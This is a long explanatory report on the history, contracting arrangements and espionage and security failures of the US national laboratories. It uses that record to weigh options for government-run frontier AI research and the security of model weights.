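# What the history of US national laboratories predicts about government-run frontier AI research

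## What are the national laboratories, and what would government-run AI research mean?

The US national laboratories are 17 research institutions that the Department of Energy (DOE) owns or sponsors. The system began with the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Today some of the laboratories design and maintain nuclear weapons, while others run particle accelerators, X-ray sources and supercomputers for visiting scientists who publish their results. Since November 2025 they have also been central to the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led federal programme to speed up science with AI. The laboratories have done powerful, expensive and partly secret work for eight decades, and they are the nearest American precedent for a public institution that would build the most capable AI systems or study them from the inside.

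### From the Manhattan Project to the Department of Energy

In 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District to develop the atomic bomb. A Department of Energy timeline lists its main sites: plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate uranium isotopes; reactors at Hanford, Washington, to produce plutonium; and a weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The government lacked the technical and managerial capacity to run all this itself. Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, writes in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* (2024) that President Roosevelt therefore enlisted industrial firms such as DuPont and Union Carbide to do the work under federal supervision. According to the National Academies, other operators included General Electric, which ran Hanford and its research; the University of Chicago, which had a laboratory at Argonne;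 and Monsanto, which ran the laboratories at Oak Ridge with considerable help from the University of California.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the wartime operating contract a permanent legal arrangement, as Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues point out in *Executive Report* (2015). They sat on a commission that Congress created to review all 17 laboratories. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over in 1947. One of its first acts was to found Brookhaven, in New York State, because Columbia, Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other universities had asked for a major atomic research laboratory, so the system had an academic side almost from the start. Ten of today's 17 laboratories date from the AEC's years, including Lawrence Livermore (1952), the second centre for weapons design, and Fermilab (1967), a particle physics laboratory.

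The AEC both promoted and licensed nuclear power, and in 1974 Congress split the two jobs. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an Energy Research and Development Administration began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The research agency took over the laboratories, along with coal research from the Department of the Interior, solar heating work from the National Science Foundation and car engine work from the Environmental Protection Agency (Buck 1982, *A History of the Energy Research and Development Administration*). It started with 7,222 employees and an estimated budget of $3.6 billion. Its first head, Robert Seamans, put the headquarters in downtown Washington instead of the AEC's old offices in Maryland. Buck suggests he may have done this to dispel the idea that the AEC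 was simply carrying on under another name.

The energy research agency lasted less than three years. On 1 October 1977 it merged into the new Department of Energy (DOE), which has overseen the laboratories ever since. In 2000 a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), took charge of the weapons laboratories. The parent body changed repeatedly, but most of the sites and the basic form of contract stayed the same, so a problem that recurred under the AEC, the energy research agency and DOE is hard to blame on the management of any one of them.

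### The 17 laboratories today

Glauthier and colleagues counted over 55,000 laboratory staff in 2014. That year the laboratories received $11.7 billion from DOE and $14.3 billion in total, including work for other agencies and outside partners. DOE's funding has since grown, at least before adjusting for inflation. The fiscal year 2026 entries in the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026) add up to about $21.4 billion for the 17 laboratories, and slightly more than half of that goes to three of them.

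| Group | Laboratories | Staff, 2014 (Glauthier and colleagues) | DOE funding, fiscal 2026 (Department of Energy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons (under the NNSA) | Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia | about 26,200 | $11.0 billion |
| Science (under DOE's Office of Science) | Ames, Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, SLAC, Thomas Jefferson | about 23,000 | $7.4 billion |
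| Applied (under other DOE offices) | Idaho, National Energy Technology, Rockies, Savannah River | about 7,600 | $3.0 billion |

Funding varies widely within the groups. Los Alamos gets $5.1 billion from DOE in fiscal 2026, about a hundred times as much as Ames, a materials laboratory in Iowa. Readers may know the Rockies laboratory better by its former name, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. PV Tech's *US DOE proposes 52% cut to National Laboratory of the Rockies funding* (2026) uses both names.

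The weapons and science laboratories differ mainly in who may see their work. The weapons laboratories keep the US nuclear stockpile reliable without test explosions, and much of what they know is Restricted Data, a legal category that makes information on nuclear weapons design secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The science laboratories mostly do open research and let outsiders use their machines. By the Department of Energy's count, the Office of Science's 27 shared facilities serve nearly 40,000 users a year. Several science laboratories also do security work. Argonne's 2026 budget of $910 million, for example, includes $12.5 million for weapons activities.

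### How the operating contract works

Sixteen of the 17 laboratories are government-owned and contractor-operated (GOCO). The federal government owns the site and equipment, and DOE hires a contractor to run the laboratory. The contractor may be a university, a non-profit, an industrial firm or a company set up jointly by several of these. In 2014, Stanford University ran SLAC, the non-profit Battelle ran Pacific Northwest, and a company called Los Alamos National Security ran Los Alamos. The contractor employs the staff, so they are not civil servants.

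DOE and Congress choose the research areas and the funding for each, and the laboratory's managers choose the methods, the staff and the day-to-day priorities. Glauthier and colleagues summarise this division as the government setting the "what" and the contractor working out the "how".

GAO's *Performance Evaluations Could Better Assess Management and Operating Contractor Costs* (2019) explains in detail how DOE pays the contractor. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.) The contract has no price fixed in advance; it is worth whatever DOE commits to it each year from the money Congress has approved. The contractor draws funds directly from federal accounts instead of sending invoices, and enters its costs in DOE's books every month. The government reimburses all allowable costs, whether or not the contractor completes the work. The usual justification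 is that nobody can predict what a piece of research will cost.

The contractor can earn a fee on top of its costs. Part of the fee may be fixed and part may depend on a yearly evaluation, and some contracts also let a contractor earn an extra year of operation for good marks. The Department of Energy (DOE) publishes the grades for its science laboratories. From 2006 to 2016, DOE generally paid out more than 90 per cent of the performance fees available, and GAO found only three cases in which a contractor got half or less, after a major accident and after safety and security problems. About half of DOE's 2015 spending on such contracts went to operators that had faced no competition or had been the only bidder.

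DOE relies unusually heavily on this arrangement. It committed $46.3 billion to contracts in fiscal 2023, and about 79 per cent of that went through management and operating contracts, the formal name for these agreements, according to GAO's *Department of Energy Contracting* (2024). That share includes weapons factories and clean-up sites as well as laboratories. Poneman counts over 95,000 contractor staff in the DOE network and says some 14,000 federal officials supervise them, at least in theory.

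The same 16 laboratories also have the legal status of federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). Under the federal purchasing rule *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, an FFRDC must meet a special long-term research need that neither an agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. It gets access to government and supplier data, including companies' proprietary data, that a normal contractor would not see. In exchange, it must act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, avoid conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It is not supposed to use its privileged access to compete with private firms. An FFRDC working on AI would therefore be well placed to examine a company's unreleased model, but the limit on competition would make it a poor choice for offering a rival product.

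The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) counted 42 FFRDCs. Their staff work for contractors, so many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply. Contracts run for up to five years, but the sponsoring agency can renew them after a review. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had been operating under the same contract since 1964.

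The National Energy Technology Laboratory, which works mainly on fossil fuels, is the exception among the 17 because federal employees do its research. The other 16 are "government-run" only in a loose sense. The government owns, funds and directs them, but a private or academic organization does nearly everything else at each one.

### What "government-run AI research" could mean

"Government-run AI research" could mean several arrangements that share little beyond public funding. The most modest is a testing laboratory, whose staff would examine companies' models for dangerous abilities but build none of their own. A public research laboratory would go further and train its own models, for science, for safety research or to give universities models to study that no company controls. In a partnership, companies would keep their models and staff, while the state supplied computers, electricity,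 secure buildings or classified data in return for access or influence. A single state project would gather leading researchers and a large share of the country's computing power into one programme under one chain of command, which is roughly what people mean by a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Nationalisation would move an existing company, or its key assets, into state ownership or direct state control. The most important of those assets would be the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, because anyone who copies them has the system.

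These labels are broad, and the laboratory contract suggests what to ask about any particular scheme: who owns the weights and the computers, who employs the researchers, who decides what they work on, and who earns money if it goes well. These can be different parties. For example, a private operator could employ the whole staff of a nationalised company, as one does at Los Alamos.

Poneman thinks the comparison with the atomic bomb soon fails, because in AI the leading developers, the intellectual property and the investment are all in the private sector, and it is too late for governments to monopolise the technology. He favours partnership, citing Idaho National Laboratory, which helps competing reactor companies with their designs and uses separate teams of scientists to keep each company's secrets from the others. His objection is serious for a state project or a public laboratory that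 tried to match the leading companies from scratch. It applies much less to a testing laboratory, which needs access to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) but does not have to build it. Nationalisation would avoid the objection by taking over what the companies have, provided the staff stayed.

Of these options, the historical record bears most directly on public laboratories, testing and partnerships with industry. The evidence on nationalisation is indirect, because none of the 17 laboratories began as a commercial company that the state took over.

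### How one history can support a prediction

There is only one DOE laboratory system and no private equivalent to compare it with, so a spy at Los Alamos or a cost overrun at Livermore does not show that public ownership caused the problem. Nor can anyone calculate a failure rate for "government laboratories" and apply it to AI. The record can still show the mechanisms behind such events, including who had access to what, who had a reason to keep quiet, and who paid when a project ran late. An episode helps predict what would happen in a public AI institution only if the same conditions would hold there, in which case something similar is likely.

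Differences between the laboratories help to test such accounts, though none isolates a single cause. The weapons and science laboratories share an owner and a form of contract but differ in secrecy. Glauthier and colleagues found that trust between DOE and its laboratories had eroded, and that some laboratories, especially under the Office of Science, had much better relations with the department than others. In *Making the National Labs More Effective* (Conover 2016), Thom Mason, then director of Oak Ridge, said that he saw no such problem at his own laboratory and that it was "probably more problematic" in the NNSA. Public ownership alone cannot explain a difference between two sets of publicly owned laboratories. Secrecy could, but the weapons laboratories are also larger on average, handle more dangerous materials and answer to a different agency. Oak Ridge and Livermore, with 4,300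 and 5,700 staff in 2014, at least allow a comparison at similar size.

The National Energy Technology Laboratory allows another comparison, because federal employees run it rather than a contractor. Glauthier and colleagues judged its research less consistent than that of the best laboratories and wanted DOE to consider turning it over to a contractor. But only about 10 per cent of the laboratory's money supports its own research. The rest goes to outside projects and programme management, which the commission thought distracted the director. Either federal operation or this distraction could explain the less consistent research, and one laboratory is not enough to separate their effects.

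Change over time is sometimes more informative. Pacific Northwest had a much stronger relationship with DOE in 2015 than ten years before, but its owner, operator and contract were the same, so something else must have caused the improvement.

We therefore compare each part of the record with what a private AI company would have done under the same pressures, such as foreign spies, a race with a rival, classified work, or the difficulty of managing ten thousand people. An episode counts against a public laboratory in particular only if the company would have done better. If the company would have done the same, the episode is a warning about AI development under any owner. In some cases, a company would probably have done worse.

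A laboratory contractor that recovers its costs and nearly always collects most of its fee has little of its own money at stake when a project goes over budget. A company spending its investors' money can go bankrupt, so it has a stronger reason to control costs. The contractor's weaker incentive comes from cost reimbursement, and a private AI company that took government work on the same terms would have it too. A public AI laboratory could avoid this problem only by agreeing on prices in advance, which is hard for research whose cost nobody can estimate.

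Outsiders have examined the laboratories far more than they have examined private AI companies, which biases the whole comparison. More than 50 commissions, panels and studies reviewed the laboratories in the four decades before 2015, many at the direction of Congress. Classification has hidden some of the laboratories' failures, but a great many are documented. A longer list of known failures at the laboratories is therefore not, by itself, evidence that they fail more often than the companies.

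## Who took secrets from the laboratories, and how?

The laboratories' best-known failures are losses of secrets. Most of the people who admitted taking them had clearances and worked at the laboratories, and investigators usually identified them years later, often with evidence from outside the laboratories. Some famous losses are still inferences, because the United States knows that a foreign government had the information but nobody has shown who supplied it or which building it came from.

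### Four Soviet spies at wartime Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, fled to England in 1933. According to Pruitt, writing for the History channel, he had already offered to spy for the Soviet Union by the time he became a British citizen in 1942. He came to the United States in late 1943 with a group of British scientists, and the Americans relied on his British clearance. He first worked on the theory of the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, and then moved to Los Alamos.

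Los Alamos officially practised compartmentalisation, limiting each worker to the secrets needed for their own task. But members of the scientific staff, including Fuchs, had much broader access, as the laboratory historian Carr explains in *Oscar Seborer* (2020). Fuchs attended technical meetings across divisions, wrote reports with his division leader, Hans Bethe, and knew something about the work of every major part of the laboratory. He also understood implosion better than almost anyone. In an implosion bomb, explosive charges squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain an explosive chain reaction.

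Fuchs passed material to Harry Gold, a courier from Philadelphia. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that security services watched both weapons scientists and Soviet officials, so a direct meeting between them would have been conspicuous. Gold looked unremarkable, and nobody was watching him.

Codebreakers, not laboratory security, exposed Fuchs. The Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA, 1950) recorded that an agent with the cover name REST appeared in Soviet messages from 1944, and that the FBI and British intelligence identified him as Fuchs in August 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that month. According to Time's *Spies*, an earlier clue was Fuchs's name in a notebook among the papers of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, but four years passed before his arrest. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years.

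The confession led the FBI to Gold, who told them everything. Wellerstein attributes Gold's openness to the same hunger for approval that had made him a willing courier. Gold led them to David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, and to Greenglass's sister and brother-in-law, Ethel and Julius Rosenberg. Greenglass knew the shapes of the bomb's explosive charges and how the laboratory cast them. Carr thinks this knowledge interested Soviet designers but was limited in scope.

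Theodore Hall was 19, the youngest scientist on the project, when he decided to give secrets to the Soviet Union in 1944. His information reached Moscow before Fuchs's, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. He used a different courier, so Gold's testimony did not help the case against him. Wellerstein writes that by the 1950s the FBI had a good idea of what Hall had done but lacked the evidence for a clear case, and he was never charged. The public learned of his spying only in the 1990s, after the government released the decrypted Soviet cables.

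The public did not learn of the fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, until 2019. He was an Army technician who worked on the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021), an informant exposed him to the FBI in 1955, after he had moved to the Soviet Union. Nobody has found evidence of exactly what he took. Carr argues that compartmentalisation would have made it very hard for him to see important documents from other groups, and probably impossible to get critical design records from other divisions. But laboratory policy did allow safes to stay open while someone with access watched them.

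These cases suggest that compartmentalisation limited what technicians could give away but did little to restrict a senior theorist. Other wartime precautions achieved less. Security officers listened to telephone calls and read the mail, yet they caught no spy at Los Alamos. The Federation of American Scientists, citing the project's official history, reports that one counterintelligence agent on the wider project worked as a hotel clerk for over two years. The FBI and Army intelligence identified one project chemist, Clarence Hiskey, as a Soviet source, but he escaped punishment too, according to Klehr and Haynes's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*.

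Investigators also overestimated how much they had found. In August 1950 AFSA reported that the FBI had arrested every major figure in the wartime atomic spy ring. Hall was still free, and the FBI did not learn about Seborer for another five years.

### How much time did the Soviet Union save?

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy considered Fuchs the most damaging spy in history, Time reported. Gordon Dean, the AEC chairman, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists cited estimates of about two years for all the spies together. The historian John Earl Haynes goes further, arguing in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies* that Soviet scientists avoided all the Americans' dead ends and so needed only a fraction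 of the cost, time and manpower.

Haynes has a point about the blind alleys. Plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, which would set off a simple gun-type bomb too early, so Los Alamos had to turn to implosion. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway explains that the Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test, and that Fuchs's information on this problem was completely new to them. He adds that the first Soviet bomb copied the American plutonium design because its makers were under pressure to finish quickly. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that two separate spies had given them that design. The second source was probably valuable as confirmation, because Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief who ran the project, had suspected that earlier intelligence from Britain was a trap.

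The claim about time and manpower fits less well with Holloway's other evidence. Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and it took four years to produce a bomb, about a year longer than the Manhattan Project. By 1951 over 600,000 people worked on it, roughly half of them finding or mining uranium. Problems with plutonium production closed the first reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. A bomb design could not solve any of these problems. Wellerstein notes that the Soviets did not entirely trust the stolen information and repeated the work independently, which makes the time saved hard to calculate.

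One to two years therefore seems a reasonable guess. For comparison, Soviet scientists found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and the head of the scientific programme estimated that this alone saved a year in building their first experimental reactor.

A stolen AI model could be more useful to a thief than Fuchs's information was to the Soviet Union, which still had to find uranium and make plutonium. A thief with a model's weights would need only enough computers to run it.

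### The W-88 warhead and the Cox Committee

China's suspected thefts are harder to trace. In the first public case, US investigators believed that China had obtained neutron bomb data from Livermore in the late 1970s or early 1980s. The suspect lost his job at the laboratory, but the government lacked the evidence to charge him. In the second, physicist Peter Lee admitted in 1997 that, on a trip to China in 1985, he had told Chinese nuclear scientists about classified Los Alamos work that used lasers to simulate thermonuclear explosions. The government did not charge him with espionage, partly because DOE had declassified the laser information in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. A court sentenced him to a year in a halfway house. His lawyer said Lee had wanted to help Chinese colleagues and improve his own reputation.

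The third case caused a political crisis. In 1995 a Chinese national brought US officials a cache of documents, including a 74-page Chinese one from 1988. It contained dozens of facts about US warheads, mostly in a two-page chart, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001). Some of the most important details concerned the W-88, a compact warhead for the Trident II submarine missile. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the man. Nobody knows why China would reveal its spying this way, but the American experts who studied the document agreed that it contained genuine secrets.

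In May 1999, a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen classified information on seven US warheads, including every type then on US ballistic missiles, and that this had put China's design knowledge "on a par with our own". The US intelligence agencies had been more cautious a month earlier. They concluded that China had obtained weapons information by espionage and that this had probably sped up the design of its future weapons. But they did not know whether China had actual blueprints, and they saw no apparent modernisation of its deployed missiles.

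The two assessments differ mainly over how much of China's progress came from spying. China tested small, modern warheads between 1992 and 1996, but it also had its own physicists and a large open literature. The physicist W. K. H. Panofsky, in a Stanford critique of the Cox report, argued that nobody could separate the contributions of these sources. According to Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who had visited them, Chinese weapons scientists said that they had begun work on small warheads in the 1970s and that a lack of supercomputers had held them back, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. A former Cox Committee lawyer replied to the Stanford critics that the committee's main findings rested on classified evidence, which outsiders could not check.

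No one has established that the W-88 data came from a laboratory. The FBI concentrated on Los Alamos until April 1999, then widened its search. In 2000 it turned to the Pentagon and its contractors, because intelligence analysts now thought that China had taken more missile technology than nuclear secrets. A panel under former senator Warren Rudman reviewed laboratory security in 1999 and concluded in *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (reproduced by the Arms Control Association) that the evidence in most such cases supported "plausible inferences" but not "irrefutable proof".

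### Wen Ho Lee

Wen Ho Lee was the only person the government jailed in connection with the W-88 inquiry, and it never charged him with espionage. Lee, a US citizen born in Taiwan, worked on computer codes in X Division, which designs thermonuclear weapons at Los Alamos. In 1993 and 1994 he gathered weapons files on the classified computer network, moved them to an open one, and copied most of them to nine portable tapes. He made a tenth tape in 1997. The material came to more than 800 megabytes, or over 400,000 pages.

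Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI director Louis Freeh later defended the prosecution before the Senate. According to their statement, *Investigation and Prosecution of Dr. Wen Ho Lee* (2000), Lee removed classification markings and overrode controls that should have prevented accidental transfers to the open network, which people outside Los Alamos could reach. The downloading took nearly 40 hours over 70 days.

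Investigators missed all this while looking for the source of the W-88 leak. In May 1996, DOE's own inquiry named Lee and his wife Sylvia as the most likely suspects. The Justice Department later asked a prosecutor, Randy Bellows, to review the case. One chapter of *The Bellows Report* (2000), *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, found serious faults in DOE's work. A panel of weapons experts had reached limited conclusions about what China had obtained, but DOE misrepresented them to the FBI, which made the premise of the investigation "blatantly inaccurate". DOE had assigned a single investigator with little legal authority. As officials redrafted DOE's report, a broad search for suspects became what the reviewers called a "virtual indictment" of the Lees. The FBI then ignored nearly all the other people and sites that might have been the source.

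The Senate committee put more weight on Lee's conduct and on the chances to stop it:

- In 1993 a monitoring system at Los Alamos flagged his unusually large transfers. Nobody told the FBI or DOE's counterintelligence staff.
- In 1994 the FBI heard that he had helped Chinese scientists with codes and software, but it did not examine his computer.
- In 1996 the FBI asked about access to the computer and decided that it needed a warrant. Lee had signed a consent to monitoring the year before, but the form was in neither his security file nor his personnel file.
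- In 1997 the Justice Department refused to take the FBI's surveillance request to court.
- In December 1998 DOE's contractors wrongly reported that he had passed a lie-detector test. The tapes were still in his office that day, according to Lee.

DOE pointed out that the monitoring system flagged about 180 users in an average week, so an alert alone did not mean much. The committee replied that someone could have compared the flagged names with the names of people already under investigation. This comparison would have taken little work and might have exposed the copying in 1994.

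Lee also kept his access, which the FBI wanted so that he would not realise he was a suspect. In August 1997 Freeh told DOE to stop letting the investigation influence its decision about Lee's access, but DOE did nothing until December 1998. For almost all of the full investigation, Lee could enter a vault of 50,000 classified documents and use the division's classified computers, as the Attorney General's Review Team found in *Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments*, the opening chapter of the Bellows report. He made the tenth tape during this period.

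The two official accounts agree that Lee deserved investigation, and both reject the charge that officials chose him because of his Chinese ancestry. They disagree more about blame. Bellows's team thought that DOE's false premise had directed the FBI towards the Lees. The Senate committee thought that the FBI should have questioned that premise, since the Chinese document alone justified a broad investigation and the tip about software had nothing to do with the W-88. Both criticisms can be correct, because DOE gave the FBI a bad lead and the FBI followed it for almost three years without checking it.

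The government arrested Lee on 10 December 1999 and charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information. It held him without bail, in solitary confinement, while prosecutors argued that the files could change the world's strategic balance. At a hearing in August 2000, defence experts testified that most of the information was already known, and an FBI agent corrected earlier testimony that had made Lee look deceptive. Reno and Freeh objected that the defence experts had not reviewed the tapes. The Congressional Research Service describes the information as not classified at the time, but Reno and Freeh maintained that DOE had told them it was Secret Restricted Data.

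The secrecy of the evidence also weakened the prosecution. An initial ruling by the judge, James Parker, suggested that prosecutors would have to reveal sensitive weapons information at a public trial, which they were unwilling to do. On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count, and Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served. Parker told him, "I sincerely apologize to you, Dr. Lee," according to ABC News (*Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*).

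Seven tapes were missing, and just before the plea Lee revealed that he had made copies. The government had proved that he copied the files, but not that anyone else received them. His reasons for making the tapes remained unclear.

### Later insiders and network intrusions

While Lee was in custody, Los Alamos lost two of its emergency search team's hard drives, which held sensitive nuclear information. In June 2000 the energy secretary responded by ordering a review, *Science and Security*. The drives turned up behind a photocopier, and investigators never showed that anyone had stolen them.

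The physicist Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni presented a different problem, because cancelling his access when he left Los Alamos in 1988 could not remove what he remembered. Twenty years later he offered to help Venezuela develop nuclear weapons, but he was dealing with an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official. He expected payment, and he had long resented the rejection of his ideas for laser fusion. He pleaded guilty and received a five-year sentence in 2015. The government did not accuse Venezuela of seeking or receiving anything.

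Hackers can break into laboratory networks without a clearance or a former colleague's help. In December 2020 DOE and the NNSA found evidence of a large espionage campaign in their networks, with suspicious activity at Sandia and Los Alamos, according to Security Magazine's *Hackers accessed systems at the National Nuclear Security Administration*. Defense Daily's *House Committee Leaders Seek DoE Documents About Russian Hack That Targeted Livermore* reported that in early 2023 congressional leaders asked about Russian hackers who had reportedly targeted three laboratories, partly by creating fake login pages to collect passwords. Later that year a group called SiegedSec stole data from Idaho National Laboratory's personnel system, according to TechRadar's *A top US nuclear energy testing facility has been hit*.

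In July 2025 attackers exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at hundreds of organisations, including the NNSA. Microsoft identified three Chinese groups using the flaw (Salem, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*, 2025). The attackers reportedly took no classified or sensitive data from the agency (Quartz, *A Microsoft software flaw gave hackers access*).

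These reports show that outsiders could get into office networks and personnel records, but they describe no theft of warhead designs. Keeping such files on separate networks makes them much harder for outsiders to steal, but it did not stop Lee, who had legitimate access to the classified network and moved the files to an unclassified one himself.

### What guards and fences could have stopped

| Case | Who had access | Apparent motive | What was at risk | What the evidence establishes |
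|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Cleared scientist | Ideology | Documents and know-how | Espionage, by confession |
| Hall | Cleared scientist | Ideology, perhaps ego | Bomb design information | Espionage, from decrypted cables and a guarded admission |
| Greenglass | Cleared machinist | Ideology and family ties | Details of explosive charges | Espionage, by confession |
| Seborer | Cleared technician | Ideology | Probably details of firing circuits | Strong evidence of espionage, but not of what he took |
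| Peter Lee | Cleared scientist | Reputation, wish to help colleagues | Know-how, in conversation | Disclosure, by guilty plea |
| W-88 data | Unknown | Unknown | Warhead information | China had the data, but the source is unproven |
| Wen Ho Lee | Cleared scientist | Unknown | Computer files | Copying, but no transfer to another person |
| Mascheroni | Former scientist | Money and grievance | Know-how | Attempted disclosure to a false buyer |
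| Network intrusions | Outsiders | Espionage in some cases | Office networks and staff data | Access, and theft of personnel data at Idaho |

No one in these cases broke into a laboratory or a vault, though good physical security may have discouraged people from trying. The Rudman panel thought the laboratories' physical protection was generally strong but their personnel and computer security was weak. Searches at the gate might have found documents or tapes, but they could not have stopped Fuchs, Peter Lee or Mascheroni from telling others what they knew.

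Personnel checks would have helped in some cases. Fuchs had been an active Communist in Germany, which a thorough background investigation might have uncovered. In 1983, Wen Ho Lee gave the FBI false answers about his contact with an espionage suspect, but the bureau did not formally give DOE the damaging information that might have led the department to revoke his clearance. Money mattered in Mascheroni's case, but the wartime spies acted mainly from conviction, so a search for unexplained wealth would probably have missed them.

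Public ownership does little to explain why insiders could take so much. Fuchs needed broad knowledge to do his job, and a private AI company also has to give some engineers access to its models and training methods. Government organisation had more to do with the long delay in Wen Ho Lee's case. Los Alamos had the computer records, the FBI suspected him, and DOE controlled his clearance. A company that held its own records and controlled its own staff's access could have put these together faster, but would still have needed the FBI to tell it about his foreign contacts.

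## Why did security reforms keep failing, and would a public laboratory guard AI models better?

Many warnings about security at the weapons laboratories came before the Wen Ho Lee case. The U.S. Senate's *The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board Report on DOE* (2000) records a June 1999 hearing before four committees, at which Senator Jim Bunning counted 19 reports on lapses in the weapons complex and complained that no one had taken responsibility. The committees had met to discuss a new inquiry that examined why the earlier warnings had led to so little change.

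### The Rudman inquiry

On 18 March 1999, President Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), a group of outside advisers, to examine the threat to the weapons laboratories and the measures against it. Its chairman, Warren Rudman, formed a panel with a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, a Stanford physicist and a former chairman of Goldman Sachs. In 90 days the panel and its staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses, reviewed more than 700 documents and visited five laboratories and plants. The panel's mandate covered management and structure, and it had no authority to judge how far stolen secrets had advanced another country's weapons.

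The panel thought responsibility for security was so scattered that nobody really held it. When its members asked senior DOE officials whom they reported to, the officials invariably answered, "It depends." Until early 1999, one laboratory, Sandia, answered to nine DOE security organisations. Security money was spread over many offices, which could divert it to other things. A 1998 government assessment found that DOE had no adequate way to reward or punish contractors for day-to-day security, short of cancelling their whole contracts.

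This problem was older than DOE. The Rudman panel cited an admiral who resigned as the AEC's director of security in 1949. He told Congress he had lost confidence in the programme because the field offices were in charge and he had little more than an advisory staff at headquarters.

DOE had nine secretaries in its first 22 years, and this turnover made reforms easy to outlast. In 1990 a task force under Secretary James Watkins found the direction and oversight of security unacceptable and drew up reforms, but a new administration arrived two years later and the reforms almost entirely disappeared. Deputy Secretary Charles Curtis drew up another list of reforms in late 1996, and DOE dropped it after he left. In the panel's view, career officials at DOE and the laboratories had learned to defeat reforms by waiting. DOE officials disputed and delayed even President Clinton's February 1998 directive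 ordering changes to counterintelligence.

The panel also blamed the laboratories' culture. It described scientists who resented rules from administrators with only a vague idea of their research, and managers whose attitude to security ranged from "grudging accommodation to smug disregard". This explanation is harder to check than one based on the organisation chart, because the panel's witnesses disagreed about what the culture was and senior officials spoke on condition of anonymity.

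The spending figures are better evidence that security was a low priority. DOE's spending on safeguards and security fell by roughly a third over the decade before the report. Meanwhile, the number of people visiting the main weapons laboratories from countries that DOE considered sensitive rose from 500 a year in the late 1980s to more than 1,600 in the mid-1990s. In fiscal 1997 DOE spent only $2.3 million of its $3.7 million counterintelligence budget.

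DOE had been more willing to pay for guards. In the mid-1980s, after a report on terrorism, it roughly doubled its security budget to pay for guard towers, vehicle barriers, helicopters and alarms. By 1996 Los Alamos owned more than four weapons for every armed officer. The panel noted that a foreign agent would not need to shoot his way in, because he could probably apply for a pass and start a conversation. Guard towers are easier to add than checks on colleagues and visitors because they do not slow research.

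The panel was much more careful about the damage to US security, which it called unknown and perhaps unknowable. It criticised both the politicians who presented possible losses as disasters and Energy Secretary Bill Richardson, who had assured Americans that their nuclear secrets were safe. Its findings are therefore much better evidence of weak management than of how many secrets were lost.

The panel recommended moving the weapons work into either a semi-autonomous agency within DOE or a wholly independent agency like NASA. Its members debated the two options at length but all agreed that the laboratories should never go to the Department of Defense. They also warned that reorganisation would almost certainly not be enough unless staff came to see security as part of their daily work.

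### Was NASA a fair comparison?

The panel argued for a new structure by calling the previous 20 years "a controlled experiment of a sort". It said that NASA, DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency) and DOE had all produced good science, but that DOE's security record was abominable while the other two had respectable ones.

The comparison with NASA and DARPA is weak. DARPA runs no laboratories. Its small staff pays companies and universities to do the research, and many of its secrets are therefore kept in their buildings. Most of NASA's work is public. Neither agency designed nuclear warheads, and the panel itself described the weapons laboratories as a major target for both friendly and hostile intelligence services. It also gave no figures for losses at NASA or DARPA. The panel suggested the National Security Agency as another model, but in 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor there,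 copied and leaked a vast number of classified files.

Naval Reactors, a joint programme of DOE and the Navy that designs reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers, is a closer match. Like Los Alamos, it keeps nuclear secrets and relies on government-owned laboratories run by contractors. It has a single purpose and a director who serves eight years. Senator Thad Cochran told the Senate hearing that the programme had shown nuclear secrets could be safeguarded, and he asked that any reorganisation leave it alone.

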